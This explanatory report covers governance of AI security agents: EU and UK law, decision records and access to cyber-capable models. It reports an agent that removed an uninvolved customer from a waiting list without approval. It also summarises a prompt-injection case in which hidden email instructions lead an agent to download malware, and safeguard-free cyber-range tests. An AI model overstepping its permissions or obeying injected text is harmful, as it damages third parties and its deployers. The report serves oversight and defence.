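# Governing AI in cybersecurity: audit of automated decisions, accountability for remediation, and control of access to high-capability models

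## What AI does in security work and what there is to govern

Cybersecurity is the work of keeping intruders out of computers, networks and data, and keeping services running when someone tries to break in. Software has automated parts of that work for decades. More recently, firms have begun giving AI systems jobs that used to need a trained person: searching code for flaws, judging whether an alarm is real, disconnecting machines and installing fixes. These systems often act faster than people can check them. Governing them means deciding what they may do on their own, what evidence of their decisions must be kept, who is accountable for the damage when they are wrong, and who may use the most capable ones.

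### Flaws, alerts and fixes

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its setup, that weakens security. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw. Many vulnerabilities are hard to use in practice, so finding one is only the start of an attack. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed.

Once the maker knows about a hole, it can write a patch, a change to the software that closes it. Every organisation running the software then has to install the patch, which is usually the slow part. A patch can break other programs or force a restart, so careful firms test it on a copy first and install it at a quiet hour. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new versions, find what changed, and write an exploit that works against anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

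A firm's monitoring software raises an alert when something looks unusual, such as a login from a new country or a program reading files it has never touched. Most alerts turn out to be harmless. Alert triage means deciding which alerts to dismiss, which to investigate and which to act on at once. Wrongly dismissing an alert can leave an intruder in the network for weeks, and acting on a false one may lock out a colleague or stop a customer's payment. Containment keeps an intruder from getting further, for instance by disconnecting a machine from the network or disabling an account, but it does not fix the underlying flaw. Remediation is any action that removes or limits a security problem, including containment and patching.

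Older tools automate these steps with fixed rules. A firewall blocks an address after ten failed logins, and an antivirus program quarantines a file that matches a known pattern. A person chose the condition and the response in advance, and anyone can read the rule to find out why the tool acted.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) issued with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, distinguishes AI agents from ordinary generative AI. A generative system produces text, images or other content for people to use. An agent connects such a model to other software so that it can reason, plan and act without a person stepping in. An agent given a goal, such as protecting a server, may read the logs, look up recent vulnerabilities, run commands and decide on a response that nobody specified beforehand.

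That flexibility makes the agent useful against attacks no rule anticipated. It also means that there is no rule to consult afterwards, and that only the agent's permissions limit what it can do. Attackers can also redirect an agent through the text it reads, a technique called prompt injection that has no equivalent for firewall rules. ASD and its partners give the example of a phishing email with hidden instructions that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

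### What the models can do in late 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the current limit of capability. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into by itself. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then released only to selected partners, became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network with a deliberately planted way in.

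AISI then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the model's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

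The test conditions strongly affect what a firm should conclude from the results. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what a model will do for a given user, so the figures do not describe what the public can get from the released product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the other limits AISI disclosed. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold, although the models still had no login credentials. The range had automated defences but no security staff to watch and respond. It was also smaller than most corporate networks, with no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also a smaller network to move through.

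The result is strong evidence that a current model without safeguards can turn a foothold into a full compromise of a reasonably hardened network, for less than a consultant would charge for a day. It does not show whether the model could do this unnoticed while a competent team was watching. AISI regards the result as a lower bound on the models' abilities.

Results are more uneven in tests on real products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security evaluator Irregular, reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges built on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top grade, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the grades do not fully match what is difficult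 for a model.

In a 2026 joint statement, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury judged that current frontier models exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve in cyber work, and do it faster, more cheaply and at greater scale. Irregular's results don't support that claim for every kind of security task, but it seems a sensible planning assumption for a bank, particularly since one company's safeguards don't restrict another company's model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in tests that AISI ran in 2025, and later tests found a narrower gap.

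### The same skill on both sides

Defenders have to do much the same work as attackers, who look for flaws, check that they are usable and work out how to get from one machine to the next. Penetration testing, a standard defensive service, is an attack that the system's owner has authorised. Even a programmer writing a patch needs to understand how someone could exploit the flaw, or the patch may block only one of several ways to reach it.

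AI is used for defence as well as attack. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of its own research platform, and its staff found and fixed several real problems. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which describes the partner programme for Mythos Preview, lists patch writing, penetration testing, and automated threat detection and response among the model's uses.

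The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares such models to sensors, lasers and avionics, older "dual-use" technologies with both civilian and military applications. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a laser is a physical object that customs officers can stop at a border, while people can use a model over the internet. A request to write an exploit may also look identical whether it comes from a bank's tester or a thief, and if the developer blocks such requests for everyone, defenders lose the tool too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models, and that OpenAI was offering vetted defenders a more permissive version of one of its models. Anthropic acknowledged in June that it had not yet developed safeguards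 robust enough for general release of a model like Mythos, and that it knew of no other developer that had.

Now that models have made flaws easier to find, the bottleneck, according to Anthropic, is verifying, disclosing and patching them. A firm that learns of flaws faster than its staff can fix them has an obvious reason to let AI do the fixing. The AI then goes from giving advice to changing systems that other people depend on.

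Using AI for security differs from securing AI. A preliminary draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), distinguishes three overlapping areas. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems that an organisation has brought in for any purpose. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* quotes the example of a power grid that uses AI to balance loads. "Defend" covers using AI as a security tool, including for automated incident response. "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. An agent that patches servers belongs to Defend, and limits on who may use the strongest models serve Thwart. Protecting AI systems in general is a separate field that bears on security agents mainly when an attacker turns one against its owner.

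### The parties and the rules

A security agent usually involves at least three organisations. The developer trains the underlying model. The vendor builds a security product on it, choosing the instructions, the connections to other software and the default settings. The deploying firm installs the product in its network and grants it permissions. One company can hold two of these roles. Anthropic, for example, trains the Claude models and also sells Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests patches.

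The use of AI may also harm outsiders who had no say in it. In an everyday incident that ASD described in August 2026, a user gave an AI agent a task, and the agent completed it partly by removing another customer, who had no dealings with the agent, from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved that step, and the agent could not undo it.

The rules that might bind these parties differ in who can enforce them.

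| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Courts, prosecutors and designated agencies; sometimes injured people, by suing |
| Regulation | An agency, under powers from a statute | Usually that agency, through orders and fines, subject to the courts |
| Supervisory guidance | A regulator or other public agency | Nobody directly, though a regulator may use it to interpret a binding rule |
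| Technical standard | A standards body or an agency such as NIST | Nobody, unless a law or a contract makes it binding |
| Contract | The parties who agree to it | Those parties, in court or arbitration; outsiders usually cannot |

Guidance can put pressure on firms even when it adds no new rules. The FCA and its partners say their statement is not meant to introduce new expectations, but they tied its advice to existing operational resilience rules, which do bind banks. A bank that ignored the advice and then suffered a long outage would have to justify its decision. The law firm Crowell & Moring takes a similar view of the agencies' joint guidance on agents. Its *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advises clients to expect rising compliance demands and to start building records they could defend.

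US executive orders direct federal agencies but do not by themselves create general duties for private companies. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for government review of powerful models before their wider release, but developers take part voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service notes that this could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

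### A night at a bank

A hypothetical mid-sized bank has bought a security agent from a vendor, who built it on a developer's frontier model. At 2:10 one morning the agent detects a burst of logins to a server that sends customers' payments. The logins use an administrator's account but come from an address she has never used. The server's software has a recently announced vulnerability, and the agent concludes that an intruder is probably exploiting it. By 2:14 it has isolated the server, leaving open only the management connection it needs. Half an hour later it installs the software maker's patch, restarts the server and leaves a summary for the morning shift.

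Staff reconnect the server at seven. Isolating it has delayed payments due overnight, including wages for workers at a small haulage company. Nobody at the bank knows yet whether the logins came from a thief or from the administrator working in a hotel.

Official advice to this bank favours both speed and caution. The FCA and its partners want firms to fix vulnerabilities faster, with automation where appropriate, and to consider AI-enabled defences that can match the speed of AI-driven attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants patching within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). But ASD, in its May 2026 summary of the joint guidance, tells organisations to introduce agents step by step and keep them to low-risk tasks. Isolating a payment server is risky, but so is leaving an intruder on it until seven. The bank can follow both sets of advice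 only if it has decided beforehand which actions are safe enough to automate. In their statement, the FCA and its partners allow for this by telling firms to manage the operational risks of automating fixes.

The morning shift needs to know what happened and why. Ordinary server logs will record a disconnection, a new software version and a restart. They will probably not record which logins the agent relied on, whether it considered an innocent explanation, which version of the model was running or what permission covered the isolation. In July 2026 ASD advised organisations using agents in cyber defence to keep logs of what an agent does, have a way to halt it, and make sure that people can review, audit and, where necessary, reverse its actions. One governance question is what records such a review requires.

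Another question is who had the authority to approve the agent's action, and who answers to the people it harmed. Someone at the bank switched on the setting that lets the agent isolate machines, perhaps without thinking of the payment server. The vendor may have made that setting the default, and the developer's model assessed the logins. Each company can blame another. The haulage company has a contract with the bank but not with the vendor or the developer, and its drivers may have no contract with any of the three.

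The agent could connect the logins to the vulnerability because its model contains detailed knowledge of how intruders work. Someone with the same model and no safeguards could use that knowledge to break into the server. If the developer restricts the model too tightly, the bank's agent may refuse to examine an exploit during an attack, but loose restrictions may allow the intruder to be a customer too. Governance therefore has to settle who may use a model this capable and who makes that decision.

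## Which existing rules reach AI used for security

Hardly any laws mention security agents, but many apply to banks whatever software they run. Suppose the bank with the isolated payment server has customers in the EU and Britain. Its lawyers would have to check the agent against one statute written for AI, the EU AI Act, and several that apply to any technology.

### The AI Act's critical infrastructure category

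The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI mainly by its use. It bans a few practices and places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, whose makers must manage risks, provide for logging and human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and hard to attack. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, if EU product law already requires an outside safety assessment. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. The bank's agent isn't part of a regulated product, so only Annex III could apply, and the obvious candidate there is point 2, on critical infrastructure.

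The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret point 2 as covering only AI that the provider intends as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Banking is not on the list, and the payment server is not "digital infrastructure", which means services such as internet exchange points, domain names, cloud computing and data centres. The operator must also be an organisation that a member state has formally designated as critical under a separate directive. The same system falls outside the category when an undesignated organisation uses it, as McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out.

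The bank's agent is therefore excluded regardless of what counts as a safety component, but the definition matters for a designated electricity company running the same agent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". A component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such dangers. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* calls these the purpose-based and consequence-based routes. The electricity company's agent looks like a candidate for the consequence-based route, since people could get hurt if it wrongly cut off a controller and caused a blackout.

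Recital 55 of the Act appears to rule this out. Components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes should not qualify as safety components". The European Commission gives examples of tools that fall outside for this reason:

- a honeypot, or decoy system, that identifies and neutralises threats in real time
- a tool that engages attackers in order to learn their methods
- a system that helps detect unauthorised access
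- a system that spots suspicious email addresses and stolen data

A tool that monitors a power grid's communication network for intruders is also not high-risk. The Commission notes that it only alerts staff and runs separately from the systems that control the physical grid. But the honeypot is not high-risk either, even though it neutralises threats without a person, so acting autonomously does not by itself make a security tool high-risk.

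The exclusion has a weaker legal basis than its wording suggests. A recital explains a statute but cannot override its articles, and the definition in Article 3(14) contains no exception for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The drafts also date from May, two months before the new definition. After a serious enough accident, a court could read Article 3(14) without the recital's exclusion. That seems unlikely, because recital 55 states the legislature's intention plainly and the July amendment was meant to narrow the category. Still, a vendor selling to power companies should not treat the point as settled.

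The Annex III draft also seems inconsistent. It excludes components designed solely to prevent damage by third parties from the definition of safety components, which would exclude nearly every security tool, since intruders are third parties. Yet it classifies cameras, radar and drone controls that guard the perimeter of electricity sites as high-risk because, according to the Commission, they directly protect the site's physical integrity. A digital intruder can also damage a turbine, so this distinction between physical and digital security may not last.

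### Tools that do more than security

AI that also performs a safety function is not used "solely" for cybersecurity. If the electricity company's agent watches for intruders but can also order a safe shutdown when equipment behaves dangerously, it serves both purposes, because the Commission lists triggering a safe stop as an example of a safety function. AI that supervises another safety system in real time can also count as performing a safety function.

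Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026), the guidance leaves room for treating components separately if they are genuinely separable. A vendor might therefore sell the shutdown function as its own module and keep the intrusion detector outside the high-risk rules, but that would be hard to defend if one model both detected intrusions and decided on shutdowns. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, including a customer, takes on the provider's duties.

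Biometric tools raise a similar problem, and the rules can apply to banks because this part of Annex III is not limited to particular industries. Some security products recognise people by their typing rhythm. Checking whether someone logged in as an administrator types like that administrator resembles biometric verification, which Annex III excludes. Searching a database of typing profiles to identify someone without their active involvement may count as remote biometric identification, which is high-risk. The European Commission gives a nearly identical example, a search for the person typing a fraudulent message. Citing recital 54, it also exempts biometric systems used solely for cybersecurity and data protection, but it doesn't explain which passage applies when the fraudulent message is part of a break-in. The Act bans emotion recognition at work, such as inferring anger or stress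 from employees' typing, except for medical or safety reasons.

Staff monitoring is probably the category a bank is most likely to enter by accident. The bank's agent flagged the administrator's account partly because it was in use from an unfamiliar address, so the agent must keep some record of how she normally works. Annex III, point 4(b), covers AI intended to monitor or evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, and the Commission reads "behaviour" to include profiling employees for the risk that they will break workplace rules. The provision does not cover systems that an employer uses purely to protect property and company assets, so it should not cover the bank's agent as long as the findings stay with the security team. If the bank also uses the agent's risk scores in appraisals or promotion decisions, the agent becomes a strong candidate for high-risk status. The Act's exemption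 for minor or preparatory tasks would not apply, because it excludes systems that profile people.

Some connected products may instead count as high-risk under Article 6(1). Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports on a Commission document that treated AI-based cybersecurity parts of wireless devices as high-risk. That reading appears to predate the July definition, which ties a safety function to dangers to people or property, and it may not hold under that definition.

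### When the AI Act's duties start

Even tools in these categories do not have to comply immediately. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because standards and national authorities were late. Systems on the market by the relevant date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. New copies of an exempt type and model are also exempt.

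That arrangement suits a fire alarm better than an AI agent, whose vendor may replace the underlying model several times a year. Article 111 gives no test for whether a new model counts as a significant change of design, but it would be odd if it didn't, since the model determines most of what the agent does.

Article 4 already applies to the bank, however its AI system is classified. It requires providers and deployers of any AI system to take measures to support the AI literacy of the people who operate it. Before the July amendment, they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Firms no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a given standard, but the morning shift should have had at least some training on what the agent does.

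### DORA and NIS2

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most other financial firms since January 2025. It covers all their information and communications technology (ICT), whether or not a system contains AI. Banks must manage technology risk, report major incidents, test their defences and control their suppliers. The board bears ultimate responsibility, even when the bank buys a service from outside.

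These duties cover what happened that night at the bank quite well. DORA requires a bank to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to its systems, including patches like the one the agent installed. The technical rules under DORA let banks document and approve emergency patches after installing them. An outage can be a reportable incident whether an intruder or the bank's own agent causes it.

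NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors such as energy, health, transport and digital infrastructure. They must take proportionate security measures and report significant incidents, and their management must approve and oversee the measures. Banks are on the list, but DORA takes precedence for them on these subjects. NIS2 matters more for a hospital or grid operator running the same agent. It also matters more for the vendor, because the list includes firms that manage other organisations' security. AI developers are not listed, though one that serves its model over the internet could arguably count as a cloud provider. The definition of a cloud provider is based on access to shared computing resources and was not written with AI models in mind.

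DORA covers suppliers more explicitly. It classes a company that provides a bank with continuing digital services as an ICT third-party provider, including a vendor that hosts a security agent and a developer that sells the bank direct access to a model. If the bank deals only with the vendor, the developer is a subcontractor. In either case, DORA reaches suppliers mainly through the bank, whose contract must include terms on security, assistance during incidents and ending the service, as well as audit rights if the service supports a critical function.

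EU authorities supervise a supplier directly only after designating it as critical. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) says the three EU financial authorities started with the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. They designated 19 companies on 18 November 2025. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them, along with data centre operators, telecoms companies and financial technology specialists. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on that first list, but PwC Legal expects further rounds of designations.

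Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes that the authorities designate suppliers using four criteria: how widely a supplier's failure would disrupt financial services, how important its financial customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. All four measure dependence, so a developer doesn't qualify just because its model can break into hardened networks. A developer whose model many banks have recently adopted may not qualify until the registers show that adoption. Some oversight might be indirect, since banks can buy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the designated cloud companies. But examining how a cloud company hosts a model would reveal little about how the developer trained it.

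Britain has a similar regime under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which lets the Treasury designate "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority directly oversee the services these suppliers provide to the financial sector. An AI developer could be designated if enough of the sector came to depend on it, but selling a powerful model to banks does not automatically make it a critical third party.

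### When the agent locks out a customer

If the agent disables a customer's account, data protection law also applies. The July amendment to the AI Act does not change the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

Isolating the payment server probably isn't a decision covered by Article 22. It delayed the haulage drivers' wages, but the agent was making a decision about a machine, not about the drivers. The haulage company has no claim under Article 22 because the right belongs only to individuals. Locking a particular customer out of online banking is different, since the agent has judged that person's activity and acted on it. Whether Article 22 applies then depends on how serious the effect is. A ten-minute block that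 ends with a text message is unlikely to be significant enough, but a weekend without access to money for rent or food probably is.

The bank can still automate the block if it is necessary for the customer's contract, if the law authorises it with suitable protections, or if the customer has explicitly consented. A bank will usually argue that the block is necessary for the contract because it cannot run accounts safely without fast blocking. If it relies on the contract or on consent, the customer must be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. No one has to approve each block in advance, but the customer must be able to reach someone afterwards who has the power to lift it.

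Adding an employee who approves whatever the agent recommends may not take the bank outside Article 22. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a company producing credit scores was itself making automated decisions where lenders relied heavily on the scores. A vendor that supplies fraud or intrusion scores to a bank could be in the same position. Britain has since loosened its version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. British firms may make most such decisions automatically if they tell the person and offer human review and a way to contest the result.

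### What supervisors and NIST have added

In a joint statement on powerful AI of 15 May 2026, Britain's FCA, Bank of England and Treasury said they expect boards and senior managers to understand the risks well enough to set strategy. Firms' spending should reflect the added danger of systems that their makers no longer support, and firms should consider whether their insurance is appropriate. They should know which outside software and services their networks depend on, including open-source code, and be ready to fix large numbers of flaws found by third parties. They should also be able to recover quickly after an attack.

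The statement adds no rules. The operational resilience rules behind it already require banks to identify important services, such as payments, and to set the longest disruption they could tolerate in each. Those rules do not exempt disruptions caused by a bank's own defences. The statement gives less guidance on how to govern a defensive agent, because it treats frontier AI mainly as something attackers will use.

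NIST's draft Cybersecurity Framework Profile for AI (the Cyber AI Profile) covers AI as a security tool in more depth, but it is voluntary and unfinished. NIST took comments on the preliminary draft until 30 January 2026, and in August its page for Megas, Patrick and Snyder's *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (2026) still listed the profile as a draft. Once finished, the profile could give a bank and its vendor a shared list of things to check. American banks also have their supervisors' guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, which is relevant to testing.

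### Are technology-neutral duties enough?

DORA and the British resilience rules are meant to keep payments running and data safe, so they apply whether an employee, a script or an AI agent took the server offline. A security agent is either part of the bank's own technology or a service it buys, and the rules cover both. The bank therefore can't avoid responsibility by blaming the AI.

The argument also assumes that supervisors can get what they need by pressing the bank, which will then press its suppliers. This is more doubtful, because a mid-sized bank has little power over a frontier developer. The argument further assumes that special rules for AI would do harm. If a vendor had to repeat a formal assessment before every significant update, defenders could be stuck with an older model while attackers used the latest one. This is a real problem with slow approval procedures, but requiring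 good records or a working off switch would hardly delay anyone.

The argument that existing rules leave gaps starts from the hazards of AI itself. The European Union justified separate requirements for high-risk systems by citing unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. An agent that can isolate servers has these weaknesses whether or not Annex III lists it as high-risk. DORA requires the bank to test changes to its systems, but has no specific rules for testing an agent that may respond differently to the same alert tomorrow. Supervisors could supply that detail under their existing powers, so these hazards are a stronger argument for better guidance than for a new statute.

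The rules' limited reach over developers is harder to fix. The bank remains responsible for a model that it cannot inspect and that the developer may change, while the developer has no direct obligations to financial supervisors until they designate it. Contracts help only to the extent that the developer agrees to their terms. Closing this gap would require either letting supervisors designate developers on broader grounds than dependence or imposing duties on developers directly.

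Existing rules also cover little outside the regulated sectors. If the small haulage company bought the same agent, DORA would not apply, and NIS2's road transport category covers road authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems, not hauliers. The company would still have to follow data protection law, but it would have no general duty to show that the agent was fit to shut down its dispatch system. Defenders of neutral rules can argue that a small firm's outage harms few people, but when thousands of small firms run the same agent with the same default settings, one bad update could stop all of them at once.

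I think present law covers the bank's agent, but it lacks detail and does not reach the developer. Outside finance and the NIS2 sectors, even the basic duty may be absent.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it reach the bank's agent? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and deployers of listed systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, if used solely for security; possibly, if it identifies people biometrically or evaluates staff |
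| AI Act, AI literacy | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Yes, but only through staff training and similar measures |
| DORA | Banks and most other EU financial firms | Yes |
| NIS2 | Mainly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | Not through the bank, where DORA takes precedence; possibly through the vendor |
| EU and UK oversight of critical suppliers | Suppliers that the authorities designate | Only if its vendor, developer or cloud host is designated |
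| GDPR Article 22 | Organisations that make automated decisions about people | Yes, when it locks someone out with serious effects and no real human decision |
| UK resilience rules and the May 2026 statement | UK-regulated financial firms | Yes, through the existing rules; the statement adds none |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Nobody, and still a draft when last listed in August 2026 | Only if the bank adopts it or a contract requires it |

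## What record an automated decision must leave

To judge whether the agent acted well that night, the bank's morning shift needs a decision record, not just the agent's own summary. A decision record is stored evidence of what information the agent had, what it decided and did, when, with which model and on whose authority.

### What counts as a decision

Dismissing an alert is a decision, just as isolating a server is, and auditors have more reason to worry about dismissals because they leave so little trace. People soon complain when a payment server is disconnected, but a wrongly dismissed alert interrupts nothing, so the intruder stays connected. Suppose the agent had dismissed an alert at 1:35 that night about a password reset on the same administrator's account. If the record starts at 2:10, nobody will learn that the agent could have acted 35 minutes sooner.

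For audit purposes, a decision is any point where the system chooses one course of action when its permissions allowed another. Dismissing an alert, investigating it, asking a person, acting and undoing an action all qualify. If one judgement closes 400 identical alerts, a single record listing all 400 is enough. If a fixed filter discards alerts before they reach the agent, the decision belongs to whoever wrote the filter, and the bank should record it as a change to the system.

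Inaction over time is harder to classify. The agent had patched the payment server by about 2:45 but left it isolated until staff arrived at seven. If the agent had permission to reconnect the server, each time it reviewed the isolation and left the server offline, it made a decision that needs an entry. If it never reviewed the isolation, the gap in the record is an audit finding.

### What the record should contain

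| Field | What it holds | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The alerts, logs and documents supplied to the model | Did the agent have the relevant facts, and had an attacker planted any of the text? |
| Model and version | The exact model and its settings | Which other decisions came from the same version? |
| Instructions | The vendor's and the bank's standing instructions | Did the agent depart from its instructions, or were they wrong? |
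| Tools called | Each command or query, with the reply | What did the agent check before it decided? |
| Output | The model's answer, including any stated reasons | What did the model propose? |
| Action | What the connected software actually did | Did the software carry out the proposal correctly? |
| Authority | The permission that applied, its version and who granted it | Was the agent allowed to do this, and who allowed it? |
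| Time | When the input arrived, the model answered and the action took effect | What happened first, and could a person have stepped in? |
| Outcome | What followed, including harm and any reversal | Was the decision right, and what did it cost? |

The record needs separate fields for the model's output and the action taken, because the vendor's software sits between them. The model's output might be to isolate one server, but a faulty connector could cut off the whole rack. If the record had only one of these fields, an auditor could blame the wrong company.

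*Mandato* (2026) is a design for checking an agent's actions against digitally signed permissions. It records the authority for each decision by storing the exact permissions and versions that applied, along with the result of every check. For the payment server, such an entry would let an auditor trace the decision to the setting that allows the agent to isolate machines and to the employee who switched it on.

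The record should also show what part people played in the decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions miss failures of delegation and oversight. At the bank, such logs might not show whether the agent paged the engineer on call and whether anyone answered. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns firms against offering an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, what that person could decide, what should trigger an intervention and how staff escalate a problem.

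The bank usually learns the outcome last. It may find out at nine o'clock that the administrator was working in a hotel, or three months later that she wasn't. Staff must therefore be able to add to a record without overwriting what it contained on the night of the decision.

### Logging under the AI Act and DORA

The AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems, so they probably don't apply to the bank's agent. *Article 12*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide from aai-institute, suggests that logging each run of the model and its circumstances can contribute to all of these purposes.

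Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists the fields a log must contain only for remote biometric identification systems. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. A security vendor could follow the same approach, but the Act does not require it to.

Providers must keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. *Article 26*, on the European Commission's site, sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation that financial law already requires.

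Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. The bank may hold the server logs, the vendor the instructions and tool calls, and the developer the details of the model version. All three could comply without anyone having a complete record, so the bank's contract has to specify who supplies which fields and how quickly.

DORA does bind the bank, and its technical standard, Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, is more specific about security. The text on EUR-Lex requires banks to log events including access, system changes, network traffic and general operations. Banks must protect the logs against tampering and deletion, detect failures of the logging system, and synchronise their clocks to a documented, reliable source.

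Several other provisions of the standard fit an AI agent well:

- Every person and system that accesses the bank's information needs a unique identity, and users must be identifiable for their actions at all times. An agent that borrows a shared administrator account would undermine this.
- The record of a change must include its purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcome. The people or teams that approve changes must be independent of those that request and carry them out, so the agent's own output cannot count as approval for its patch.
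- For each anomaly it detects, the bank must log when it occurred, when the bank detected it and what type it was.

The standard requires banks to record, analyse and evaluate relevant information about anomalous activity. This duty covers many dismissed alerts, but it does not expressly require banks to record why an alert was closed or which version of the model closed it. A bank could log the 1:35 password reset correctly and still not know why the agent ignored it.

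DORA's standard also largely lets the bank decide how long to keep records, though it must consider its business and security objectives, its reason for logging the event and its risk assessment. It must keep evidence about incidents securely, but no longer than necessary. A short retention period is risky for records of dismissals, because their importance may become clear only when someone discovers the intrusion. If the bank deletes them after 90 days and finds the intruder in the fifth month, it has lost the evidence it most needs. Even the AI Act's six months could be too short.

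### What trading rules add

Financial regulators have already dealt with automated decisions in trading, where algorithms buy and sell faster than people can follow and their mistakes can hurt others in the market. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, and the rules made under it therefore specify records in much more detail than the AI Act or DORA.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) sets a useful general test for records. A regulator must be able to reconstruct each key stage in the processing of every transaction. Firms may correct a record, but both the correction and the earlier contents must be easy to find, and it must be impossible to alter the record in any other way. The EU repeated these conditions in its 2025 rules for crypto-asset firms, which Springlex's *Article 2 Retention of records* (2025) reproduces.

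Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), trading firms must also be able to trace each order to the algorithm, and the trader, desk or client, responsible for it, partly so that they can cancel orders in an emergency. The prescribed order form has separate fields for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and the one responsible for executing it. For each material change to trading software, the firm must record what changed, when it changed, who changed it and who approved the change.

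High-frequency traders, whose algorithms send large numbers of orders at very high speed, must record each order immediately after submitting it. They must keep these records for five years under the chapter on *High-frequency algorithmic trading technique and final provisions*. ESMA's *Record-keeping obligations of HFT firms* (2017) quotes MiFID II's requirement that the records be accurate, be in time sequence and include cancelled orders. An agent's dismissed alerts and withdrawn actions should be recorded in the same way as cancelled orders.

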